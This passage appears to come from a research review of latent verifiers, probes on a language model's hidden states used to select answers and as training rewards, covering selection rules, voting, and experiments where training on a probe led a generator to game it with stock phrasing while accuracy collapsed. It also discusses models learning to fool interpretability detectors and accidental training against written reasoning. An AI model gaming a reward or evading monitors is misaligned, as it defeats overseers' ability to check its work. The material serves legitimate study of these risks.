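This works only because the false positives score barely higher than the correct solutions. If they scored 2 instead of 1, the same temperature would return a correct solution less than 0.1% of the time. Raising T to 0.5 would bring that back to 58%, but the rule would also return plainly wrong solutions 22% of the time.

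HedgeTune can choose the temperature too. At the best setting, true quality and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the outputs the rule returns. A lower temperature would help if higher-ranked outputs are still better on average, and a higher temperature would help if they are worse.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, reversing the relation between proxy and true score at the top of the ranking. When the reversal covered the top 5%, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. They then used small trained reward models as proxies, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Soft selection at a well-chosen temperature reached the peak quality without the later decline. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, choosing at random worked best. As in the robot tests by Khattar and colleagues,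 the best temperature depends on the verifier's errors.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune from one scorer to several. Its rule applies soft selection to a weighted sum of the scores, with weights learned from 200 questions with known answers. Wang et al. tested it on GSM8K with four small language models. Each model took a turn as the generator, and all four scored every solution by the probability they assigned to it. With Gemma-3-1B as the generator, the best ordinary best-of-n baseline averaged 59.4%, the calibrated soft rule 60.1%, and taking the highest calibrated total 62.8%. With the strongest generator, Phi-3.5-mini, all the methods were within about a point of each other.

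Choosing the highest-scoring candidate worked better than soft selection for all four generators. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better score, and soft selection lost some of that improvement.

A pool of scorers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino work this out for questions with two possible answers, where m equally good scorers each favour the right answer by a normally distributed margin with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. If every pair of scorers has correlation η, the accuracy of the pool is

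Φ( √( m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))) ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, one scorer is right 84% of the time and four independent scorers 98%. With η = 0.5, four scorers reach only 90%, and no number of them can exceed 92%. This matters for anyone who combines a latent verifier with its generator's own confidence, because both depend on the same hidden states.

### Limiting how far selection can go

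Huang and colleagues replace choosing the highest-scoring output with a rule that puts a fixed limit on how much selection can favour any output, however large n becomes. The rule requires the highest possible score, R, and a setting, β, that controls how cautious it is.

1. Sample n candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight w = max(0, (r − τ)/β), and choose the threshold τ so that the weights average 1.
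3. Go through the candidates in turn and accept each with probability w/M, where M = (R − τ)/β is the weight of a candidate with the highest possible score.
4. Return the first candidate accepted. If there is none, return one more random solution.

This rule never accepts a candidate that scores below τ, and it makes no output more than about M times as likely as it was before selection. Under best-of-n that limit is n, so it grows without bound as the user adds candidates. Under this rule, extra candidates only bring the result closer to a fixed distribution, which the table shows for the running example.

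| β | τ | M | Correct | Plainly wrong | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.22 | 2.4 | 67% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 4.2 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 12.9 | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With β = 0.1, the rule is right 96% of the time whether the user can generate 64 candidates or 10,000. Once τ is known, it examines only 4.2 candidates on average before accepting one. But if β is too small, the rule accepts only false positives.

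The theoretically recommended β is roughly ε/√C, where ε² is again the verifier's mean squared error and C is the rarity of good outputs. In the example, this β is about 0.06, which gives 95%. Users normally know neither quantity, so they would have to tune β on labelled problems. Tuning β is easier than tuning n, because a good β remains good when the compute budget grows.

Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-mini with four text reward models on three benchmarks, comparing best-of-8,192 with their rule at its best β. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response, while their rule raised it by 0.9%. Their rule had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but that GSM8K comparison was the only one in which the error ranges didn't overlap. They suspect that best-of-n is already near its best on tasks where answers are only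 right or wrong, and they expect their rule to have a larger advantage where quality is a matter of degree, as with the soundness of a proof.

The main objection to the rule is that it penalises every unusual output, including the good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call it too conservative in practice, and Block is an author of both papers. For example, if only one solution in 10,000 to a very hard problem is correct, and the verifier scores that solution 1 and everything else 0, best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. The rule with β = 0.1 returns it 0.1% of the time, however many candidates the user draws. Matching best-of-n would take a β of about 0.0001, but with that setting the rule always returns a false positive in the running example.

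*Best-of-Tails* (2026) tries to avoid this conflict by adjusting the rule for each prompt. It estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is, then moves towards the maximum when the tail is light and selects more conservatively when it is heavy. The paper reports improvements over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, the shape of the tail doesn't show whether the highest scores are wrong. No score in the running example exceeds 1, so the tail is light and the rule would favour the maximum, which at large n is nearly always a false positive.

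### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block lower the scores of particular answers instead of limiting selection as a whole. Their method, called caution, assumes that a reward model makes its worst mistakes on answers unlike those it normally sees. A small network P learns to predict the reward model's own hidden state T from the text of ordinary answers. On a familiar answer the prediction is close, and on a strange one it tends to be further off. The squared error becomes a penalty:

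adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

Suppose T has two numbers and λ is 0.5.

| Candidate | Reward r | Hidden state T | Prediction P | Squared error | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | (1.0, 2.0) | (0.8, 2.3) | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| B | 2.0 | (3.0, −1.0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 4.50 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.4) | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The reward alone selects B, the adjusted score selects A, and the penalty alone selects C, the most ordinary of the three. The adjustment rejects B whether it is an exploit or an original and correct solution. The objection to Huang and colleagues' rule therefore applies here too, but in a milder form, because a high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

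Training P requires no labels. Yu, Wu and Block trained it on up to 5,000 answers that the generator, Llama-3.2-3B, gave to GSM8K training problems. They drew up to 512 candidates per problem and scored them with a small text reward model. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
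| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raises the peak and removes most of the decline. The penalty alone does nearly as well as the combination, even though it was not trained to recognise correct answers.

On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult and mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, selecting answers by the reward model's score reduced accuracy from 17.3% to 1.7% as n increased. A score with no information would have selected candidates at random and left accuracy unchanged, so the reward model gave its highest scores to wrong answers far more often than chance would. At n = 512, the penalty alone reached 22.1% accuracy, and adding the reward halved this to 11.0%, so the penalty only partly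 offset the reward model's bias toward wrong answers.

Yu, Wu and Block suggest that a reward model relies mainly on spurious patterns when it judges problems much harder than its training problems. If so, a small set of labelled problems could reveal this reliance. In an experiment with multiple-choice science questions, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino used an artificial reward that was right less often than random guessing. The best weight for this reward was negative, because an answer it favoured was probably wrong.

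Part of caution's benefit may come from filtering out badly formatted answers. The GSM8K prompt requires a special marker before the final answer, and several of the high-reward answers that Yu, Wu and Block examined leave it out. They note that many answers contain the right number in the wrong format, and that the penalty filters these out. The accuracies on MATH-500 are also suspiciously low. In Guo and colleagues' tests of SWIFT, a Llama model of the same size reached about 50% on MATH problems with only four candidates. Many answers here may therefore count as wrong because of their format or because they hit the length limit. Comparing caution with a random choice among the correctly formatted answers would show how much of its benefit goes beyond checking format.

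The choice of hidden state matters. When P predicted the output of a network with random weights instead of the reward model's hidden states, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9% for any λ, compared with 81.0%. The versions of P that predicted most accurately selected slightly worse answers, probably because they could also predict the hidden states of strange answers.

Caution does not protect against a common misconception. In the round-trip problem, most solutions answer 50, so P predicts their hidden states well and the penalty falls on the minority that correctly answer 48.

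### Letting candidates vote

Voting resists rare false positives because an answer's influence depends on how often it appears. A false positive that makes up 1% of solutions gets about 1% of the votes at any n, while best-of-n will almost certainly select it once n is large enough. But as n grows, plain voting converges on the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

A vote weighted by the verifier's scores picks the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. If the right answer appears in 30% of solutions and the most common wrong answer in 40%, the right answer wins at large n if its average score is more than 4/3 of the wrong answer's. This is a much weaker requirement than having the verifier be reliable at the very top of its ranking.

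The table applies these rules to the running example in two cases. In the scattered case, no plainly wrong answer appears in more than 10% of solutions. In the concentrated case, one plainly wrong answer appears in 40%, and the remaining 29% are scattered.

| n | Best-of-n | Plain vote, scattered | Plain vote, concentrated | Weighted vote, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 57% | 35% | 96% |
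| 64 | 53% | 97% | 17% | almost 100% |
| 256 | 8% | almost 100% | 3% | almost 100% |

With few candidates, plain voting does worse than best-of-n because it ignores the verifier's useful information. With many, it does far better than best-of-n if the wrong answers are scattered and about as badly if they are concentrated. The weighted vote does well in all these cases because the verifier gives plainly wrong solutions a score of 0. But if the verifier is subject to the same error and scores the common wrong answer 0.9, the weighted vote does only about as well as the plain vote does when wrong answers are concentrated.

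LiLaVe's results are consistent with this. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the weighted vote had a small lead over a plain vote on the two sets of rewritten grade-school problems, and that this lead shrank as n grew. If the right answer is already the most common, a plain vote with enough samples will find it.

Weighted voting still requires the user to generate and score every candidate. Conditional majority voting reduces this work. The generator first writes one solution at temperature 0, and LiLaVe scores it. If the score is above a threshold, the user receives that solution. Otherwise, the generator writes n more at temperature 1, and the answer is chosen by an unweighted vote. If 30% of problems fall below the threshold and n is 16, the generator writes an average of 5.8 solutions per problem instead of 16. In tests on linear equations and rewritten grade-school problems, this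 method was more accurate than ordinary voting with the same number of generated solutions, mainly when that number was small.

This method also avoids selection pressure on the verifier, because LiLaVe scores only one solution instead of picking the highest-scoring of many. It suits a verifier that mostly detects difficulty, since the score is only used to identify which problems need more computation. Pooled AUROC is close to the right measure for this decision, though it is a poor guide to best-of-n performance.

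Conditional self-correction uses the score in a similar way, by having the generator revise a solution only if LiLaVe's score is low. Asking for a revision every time lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the generator often changed right answers into wrong ones. Revising only low-scoring solutions gave clear gains on linear equations and on the harder rewritten problems, and small gains on the other two benchmarks. The best threshold varied from 0.41 to 0.81, so each kind of problem needs its own labelled examples to set it. The gains at those thresholds are slightly overstated, because Piotrowski and colleagues identified the best thresholds from the same results.

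### Which remedies have reached latent verifiers

Voting has the most evidence behind it. Besides the LiLaVe experiments, CLUE and the latent reward model for Huginn both worked well when combined with voting. Latent Thinking Optimization applies soft selection to a latent verifier under another name, since its acceptance rule gives exactly the same selection probabilities as soft best-of-n. Guo and colleagues combined SWIFT with text reward models, which is a simple form of pooling without calibrated weights.

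No published experiment appears to apply HedgeTune, Best-of-Poisson, Huang and colleagues' rule or caution to a latent verifier. The first three need only scores and some labelled examples for tuning, so they would be easy to try on existing candidates. Caution would need a new T, because the versions tested so far predict the hidden states of a text reward model. The generator's own hidden states are an obvious choice, and Huang and colleagues suggest future work on using a generator's learned representations.

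HSRM is trained with a pairwise loss, so the overall level of its scores has no fixed meaning. It could work with soft best-of-n, which depends only on score differences. But conditional voting and conditional self-correction compare scores with a threshold such as 0.8, so they would work with HSRM only if its scores were first calibrated across problems.

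## When the score becomes a training signal

All the selection rules so far leave the generator unchanged. A developer can also use a verifier's scores to train the generator to write higher-scoring solutions. Reinforcement learning needs scores for a very large number of solutions, and a latent verifier can provide them with almost no extra compute. But training can exploit a verifier's mistakes much more thoroughly than choosing among a few candidates.

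### Three kinds of pressure

Let π(y) be the probability that the generator writes solution y, and s(y) the verifier's score for it. With a latent verifier, both depend on the generator's weights, because the score depends on the generator's hidden states. The average score is

J = Σ_y π(y) s(y).

Best-of-n selection changes neither π nor s. The weights stay the same, so a given text still produces the same hidden states, and every other probe on those states works as well as before. If the verifier picks a false positive, the damage is limited to that output.

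Training changes the weights, which can raise J in two ways. By the product rule, with ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights and E for the average over the generator's solutions,

∇J = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)].

The ∇log π term makes high-scoring solutions more likely, while the ∇s term changes the hidden states so that the same solutions score higher.

Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, which follow only the ∇log π term. A common version called RLOO samples K solutions to a problem and gives each an advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the others:

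Aᵢ = sᵢ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} sⱼ.

The update then makes each solution more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If four solutions to the apple problem score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their advantages are 0.53, 0.13, −0.27 and −0.40. This calculation uses only the value of each score, and the training program never computes how the score would change if the hidden states changed. But if the solution that scored 0.9 is a false positive, the generator becomes more likely to write similar solutions, and the next round of training starts from this updated generator.

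When the developer puts the score s into the training loss and differentiates through the verifier, the gradient includes the ∇s term. With a linear probe, whose score is w · h + b, this pushes the hidden states h along the direction w. A wrong solution can then score higher even if its text stays the same, so training this way is the most direct threat to the probe's accuracy.

Policy gradients also change the hidden states, but only as a side effect of changing the weights. A developer can keep this from affecting the score by running a frozen copy of the original generator over each finished solution and scoring the copy's hidden states. The score then depends only on the text, so ∇s is zero. This requires an extra pass for each solution, and it doesn't correct the scores of texts that the verifier already rates too highly.

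### One probe as selector and as reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project (Yeung and Ramaswamy, June 2026), comes closest to a controlled comparison between selecting with a probe and training on it. It uses Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the generator must combine three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. A short program can check any answer exactly.

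Yeung and Ramaswamy used Qwen2.5-0.5B as the generator, a very small language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on worked Countdown solutions. They first trained it for 100 steps of RLOO with the exact check as the reward, which raised its accuracy from about 29% to 55%. They then trained a linear probe to predict correctness from the layer-16 hidden state at the end of the written reasoning.

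On 406 held-out problems, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.98 and an average within-problem AUROC of 0.93, far above the 0.54 to 0.72 that Li and Zhu found for most of their generators on mathematical word problems. Training on the exact check also made the signal clearer, since a probe on the earlier generator reached only about 0.90.

The probe worked well as a selector. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling until a solution scored above 0.95, with a limit of 16, did about as well (67.5%) and used only 6.3 solutions on average.

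Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the same probe as the only reward for another 100 steps of RLOO. One run continued from the generator already trained on the exact check, and the other started from the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. They used the exact check only to measure accuracy during both runs.

| Step | Probe score, from trained generator | Accuracy, from trained generator | Probe score, from fine-tuned model | Accuracy, from fine-tuned model |
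|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% | 0.47 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% | 0.86 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% | 0.96 | 22% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% | 0.99 | 20% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% | 0.99 | 17% |

The paper summarises the losses as 25 and 22 points, but the two figures come from different measurements. The 25 comes from the training record above, and the 22 comes from a later evaluation of each solution's first answer. In that evaluation, the run from the trained generator lost 31 points and the run from the fine-tuned model lost 22, ending at 7.3%.

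Training on the probe never helped much. In the run from the trained generator, accuracy rose by one point in the first 20 steps and then fell. The fine-tuned model got worse almost immediately, though it had plenty of room to improve. Using the exact check as the reward instead had raised its accuracy to 55%.

This seems to have happened because the probe had partly learned style. Correct solutions in its training data tended to use structured, step-by-step language. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as "let me" and "step by step". Among solutions by the generator trained on the exact check, 15% contained at least three of these, and the count had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. By the end of the run that started from the fine-tuned model, every solution contained at least three, but most of the arithmetic was wrong and the correlation had fallen to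 0.03.

Part of the contrast may come from the amount of pressure rather than the kind. Best-of-16 can't make any solution more than 16 times as likely. Reinforcement learning usually has a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting generator. If training reached the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, it would multiply the probability of a solution with score s by a factor proportional to e^(s/β). Yeung and Ramaswamy set β to 0.001. If the penalty applies to whole solutions, a score advantage of 0.01 would eventually make one solution e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to another. Their runs stopped long before that point, but the penalty was too weak to prevent the collapse. They did not test best-of-n with thousands of candidates, which might have exposed the same weakness in the probe.

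The study is also limited to one arithmetic game and one training algorithm, with one run from each starting point. The probe's AUROC and its usefulness for selection held up with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where best-of-16 added 8.6 points, but Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't repeat the reward experiment at that size.

### Did training change what the probe's direction does?

A probe can predict correctness from a direction in the hidden states even if that direction has no effect on what the generator writes. To test whether the probe's direction had an effect, Yeung and Ramaswamy took 97 partial solutions, added a multiple of that direction to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, and let the generator continue. As a control, they did the same with random directions. They repeated the test after the run that had started from the trained generator. The table gives the accuracy of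 the completed solutions.

| Strength | Before, probe direction | Before, random direction | After, probe direction | After, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before the model was trained on the probe, the probe's direction did no better than a random one. After training, it did 8.3 points better than random at strength 1. Another direction that predicted correctness, but that training had not rewarded, did 1.5 points worse than random. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training made the probe's direction partly causal.

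This is weak evidence. Adding the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over no intervention, and most of its 8.3-point lead over the random direction arose because the random direction did unusually badly. Before the training, when the probe's direction supposedly had no effect, the random direction did better by 7.2 points. The evidence for the collapse in accuracy is much stronger.

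### Keeping an exact check in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose three safer ways to use the probe in training, all of which keep the exact check. One uses the check as the reward and the probe only to calculate the baseline. In the advantage formula, sᵢ becomes the result of the check, and the average that RLOO subtracts becomes the average probe score of the other solutions. This doesn't change the expected update, because the baseline for a solution doesn't depend on that solution and ∇log π averages to zero. A flawed probe could therefore make training noisier, but it couldn't change the generator's training objective. They wrote the code for this design but never ran the experiment.

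They did run the other two, starting from the fine-tuned model and training for 100 steps. The table compares them with ordinary training on the exact check, using 16 solutions to each of 500 problems.

| Training | Accuracy of first answer | Answers per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check alone | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Probe score multiplied by exact check | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Exact check, on the half of the solutions that the probe scores highest | 59.8% | 0.91 |

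The reward is the probe score multiplied by the check's score, which is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable form and 0 for anything else. A wrong solution therefore never gets more than 0.1. A correct solution can still get less than a wrong one if its probe score is very low. For example, a correct solution with a probe score of 0.05 would get 0.05, while a wrong one with a probe score of 1 would get 0.1. Giving wrong answers 0 would prevent this.

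The other design is best-of-K selection inside training. The generator writes eight solutions to each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores count towards the update. The exact check still supplies the reward. Selecting this way halved the average number of answers per solution to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as learning to commit early. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of the solutions contained no answer.

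Neither design collapsed, but their accuracy gains of 2.8 and 1.5 points were not statistically significant when the analysis used one solution per problem.

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that results improve as a probe has less influence on the policy gradient. They call this influence "gradient access", although none of their experiments passes gradients through the probe. Their results fit this conclusion, but every design that avoided the collapse also included the exact check in the reward, and the check may matter more than the probe's influence. Developers lack that check in the cases where a probe would be most useful as a reward.

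### Features as Rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a more encouraging result from using probes to reduce hallucinations, or false claims. The probes were used on long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model.

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each one is to be false.
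2. When a claim looks false, the generator receives a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. A third probe scores the retractions and a fourth scores the corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator with this score, multiplied by two ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model that could search the web, provided the labels for all the probes. During training, the reward probes used the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The original Gemma also rated the text itself for readability and relevance.

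After 360 training steps, the model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma when it ran with the probes and chose each correction from 32 candidates. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model's own writing, 35 from inserting corrections while it was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Training on the probes produced only part of the reduction, since the original Gemma achieved roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but without reinforcement learning.

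The probes still worked after training. Choosing among 32 corrections gave almost the same success rate whether the reward probes used the trained model's hidden states or the frozen copy's. At a fixed threshold, the monitoring probes caught 56% to 61% of the false claims, and at least 85% of the claims they flagged were false.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the trained model had lowered its hallucination count in some easy way, such as by making fewer factual claims. It made about as many per answer as the original model (63.4 against 63.6), and Gemini chose its answers over the original's 50.9% of the time. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

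The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training data and measured the results. If Gemini regularly marks some kind of false claim as correct, the probes could have learned to reward such claims without the evaluation showing it. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

They also used the reward probes for best-of-n selection with the original Gemma, and success rates rose up to n = 256. The candidates were short corrections and retractions, and a majority vote first chose between correcting and retracting, so the probe ranked only the candidates for the option that won the vote. Still, this is evidence that a latent verifier can keep helping beyond 64 candidates, the largest number tested on whole solutions.

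Several differences could explain why this training worked and the Countdown training failed. In Countdown, the probe used hidden states from the latest version of the generator, while Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy. Using a frozen copy would probably not have been enough to prevent the Countdown failure, because the misleading style was in the text, which the frozen copy would also have processed. The ratings for readability and relevance may have helped, and so may the larger model and the more flexible probes, which could weigh evidence from many tokens.

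The tasks also differ in how easy it is to earn the reward honestly. A model can retract a claim when it doesn't know the fact, but it has no such option when it can't solve a Countdown problem. No experiment has varied these features one at a time. Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might produce a model that fools the probes.

### Probes as judges of toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested two ways of using a probe as a training signal, one of which passes gradients through the probe. They prompted Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments. They trained their probes to predict a text-based toxicity classifier's outputs from the average layer-20 hidden state.

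In one method, the original model wrote five responses to each comment, and the probe picked the least and most toxic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to make the less toxic response more likely relative to the more toxic one. The probe only chose the pairs before training began, so no gradients passed through it and the model never received scores for its new responses. This method is much closer to best-of-5 selection than to the Countdown training.

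The other method trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising hidden states that the probe scored as toxic. The aim was for the model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. The probe's score was part of the loss, so gradients did pass through the probe.

Wehner and Fritz then measured how well three sets of probes detected toxicity in the new model: those used to train it, those held out from its training, and new ones trained afterwards. The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the comments.

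| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks pairs | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, one probe picks pairs | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ten probes pick pairs | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
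| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With DPO, the probes reduced toxicity and remained accurate. Probes lost more accuracy when the text classifier picked the pairs, even though that training used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favors keeping the features that separate good responses from bad ones. But each result comes from a single training run, and the toxicity rates were measured on only 100 comments, so the difference should be replicated before anyone tries to explain it.

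Passing gradients through the probes had little effect, good or bad. The penalty reduced the number of toxic responses by three in 100, which could easily be chance. The training probes lost slightly more accuracy than the others, as expected if the model was learning to avoid those particular probes. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores while keeping their order. That would not change AUROC, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more toxic responses until someone reset the threshold.

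### A reward model that follows the generator

A frozen copy keeps the score from changing as the generator learns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with a method called R2M, which adds a small module to a text reward model. The module takes in the generator's current last-layer hidden states. After each training step, R2M updates the module and the final scoring layer, using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as examples of good and bad, so it needs no new human labels.

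With Llama-3-8B as the generator, ordinary RLOO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 22.9% to 28.4%. Adding R2M raised it to 34.5%. When the module received the hidden states but was not trained on them, the win rate was 24.4%, lower than with ordinary RLOO. On a summarisation task with another generator, the win rate was 75.3% with ordinary RLOO, 81.6% with R2M and 50.6% with R2M but without that training.

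The updated reward model also agreed with the preference labels in a separate test set more often than the original did (78.6% versus 72.3%). The hidden states therefore remained useful to it after training. But R2M learns from its own rankings, so if it consistently ranks a false positive first, each update strengthens the mistake. The gains show that this effect didn't dominate on these tasks. The experiments did not test whether other probes kept out of training would still work on the final generator.

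### The dispute over training on internals

Many AI safety researchers object to any training on a model's internals, however well it performs. They want to use interpretability tools to check whether a model is deceptive or has harmful aims, and training on a tool's output could make the tool useless for this. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known statements of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025.

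Wehner and Fritz cite several experimental studies in which models learned to satisfy a detector without changing the behaviour it was supposed to detect.

Byrnes agrees that the objection applies to straightforward training of language models. He defends only a hypothetical design with separate parts for beliefs and desires, as he thinks the brain has. Language models have no such separation. In his design, a probe would read the beliefs, but the reward would update only the desires, so training wouldn't directly alter what the probe reads. He later added that such a system could still learn to repeat a deceptive plan if the probe happened to miss it.

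The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* supports this research but does not yet recommend using the method in leading models. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what people want, and the essay finds no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for hidden states. Internals might also help specify goals that are hard to express through behaviour alone, such as acting well for the right reasons. How much the training damages other tools has to be tested, and may depend on whether the model has an easier way to earn the reward than defeating the probe.

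Its author worries more about repeatedly retraining a probe while the model trains. A frozen probe might fail while the information remains in the hidden states, where a new probe could find it. If the probe keeps adapting, training pressure may eventually make the information hard for any simple probe to find. R2M's updates are an example of such retraining, although its reward model had not lost accuracy by the end of training.

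One critic replies in the essay's comments that the central issue is having a detector that training hasn't touched. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning and the hidden states. If they train on the hidden states and the bad behaviour disappears, they may only have hidden the problem. The critic also expects companies to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes harm, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

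Another commenter suspects that reinforcement learning could be worse than passing gradients through a probe, because it might find changes that defeat many probes instead of just the one used in training. The experiments with toxicity and hallucinations don't settle this, since neither compared the two methods on the same task.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts part of the objection, saying that simply passing gradients through a probe teaches a model to fool the probe. It proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. The post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* says the company also plans to control which parts of each gradient update take effect. This differs from penalising a bad thought whenever a detector finds one, but the post's author isn't sure the difference is enough.

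Both sides can therefore accept the condition that some independent measure stays out of training. In the Countdown experiment, the exact check was not part of the reward, so it still showed that accuracy was falling. Someone who saw only the probe's score, which rose to 0.99, might have thought the training had succeeded.

A second probe can share the first one's errors if both were trained on the same labels. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes pointed in quite different directions from the training probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, but both sets were trained on labels from the same classifier. The held-out probes could therefore show whether the model had evaded particular probes, but not whether it had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. For a latent verifier trained on mathematics, a better check would be to grade answers to new problems exactly and, ideally,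 inspect some of the reasoning behind the correct ones.

Developers also have to make sure that the measure stays out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes cases where training accidentally put pressure on a model's written reasoning. It warns that the same can happen to many measures that developers meant to hold out, which can make their evaluations badly misleading.

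## Latent verifiers in scalable oversight

The experiments described so far all had a trusted standard to measure against, such as an answer key, a simulator or a stronger model with web access. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. The report is only a yes or no for each law, but checking one answer could mean reading all the records.

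Most proposals try to make checking easier. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes protocols that split a hard task into parts people can judge and combine the judgements, but leaves open whether they would work for open-ended research. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges did worse than in debate when they heard only one model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because that model obscured the relevant evidence.

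These methods are limited by what an overseer can learn from the model's text. A latent verifier might avoid that limit because its input is the computation that produced the text.

### The case in four premises

The argument for using latent verifiers in oversight runs as follows:

1. When a generator answers a question, its hidden states represent whether the answer is right.
2. A probe can learn to detect that representation from answers that people can check.
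3. The probe still detects it in answers that people can't check.
4. Selecting the answers with the highest probe scores therefore improves the work.

A model may not represent whether its answers are correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* contrasts correctness with refusal. A model determines whether it refuses a question or makes up an answer, so its hidden states must encode which it will do. Correctness also depends on the world, and a model can produce an answer without representing whether it is correct. In the paper's tests, hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the question did, a difference within the noise.

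Some errors may leave no trace in a model's hidden states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe one kind of false answer whose hidden states largely overlap with those of factual answers, and another whose hidden states form separate clusters and are easy to detect. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model missed about 80% of the failures that the paper attributes to gaps in the model's capability. The premise that hidden states reveal errors is therefore most plausible for tasks that are hard for people but well within the generator's ability.

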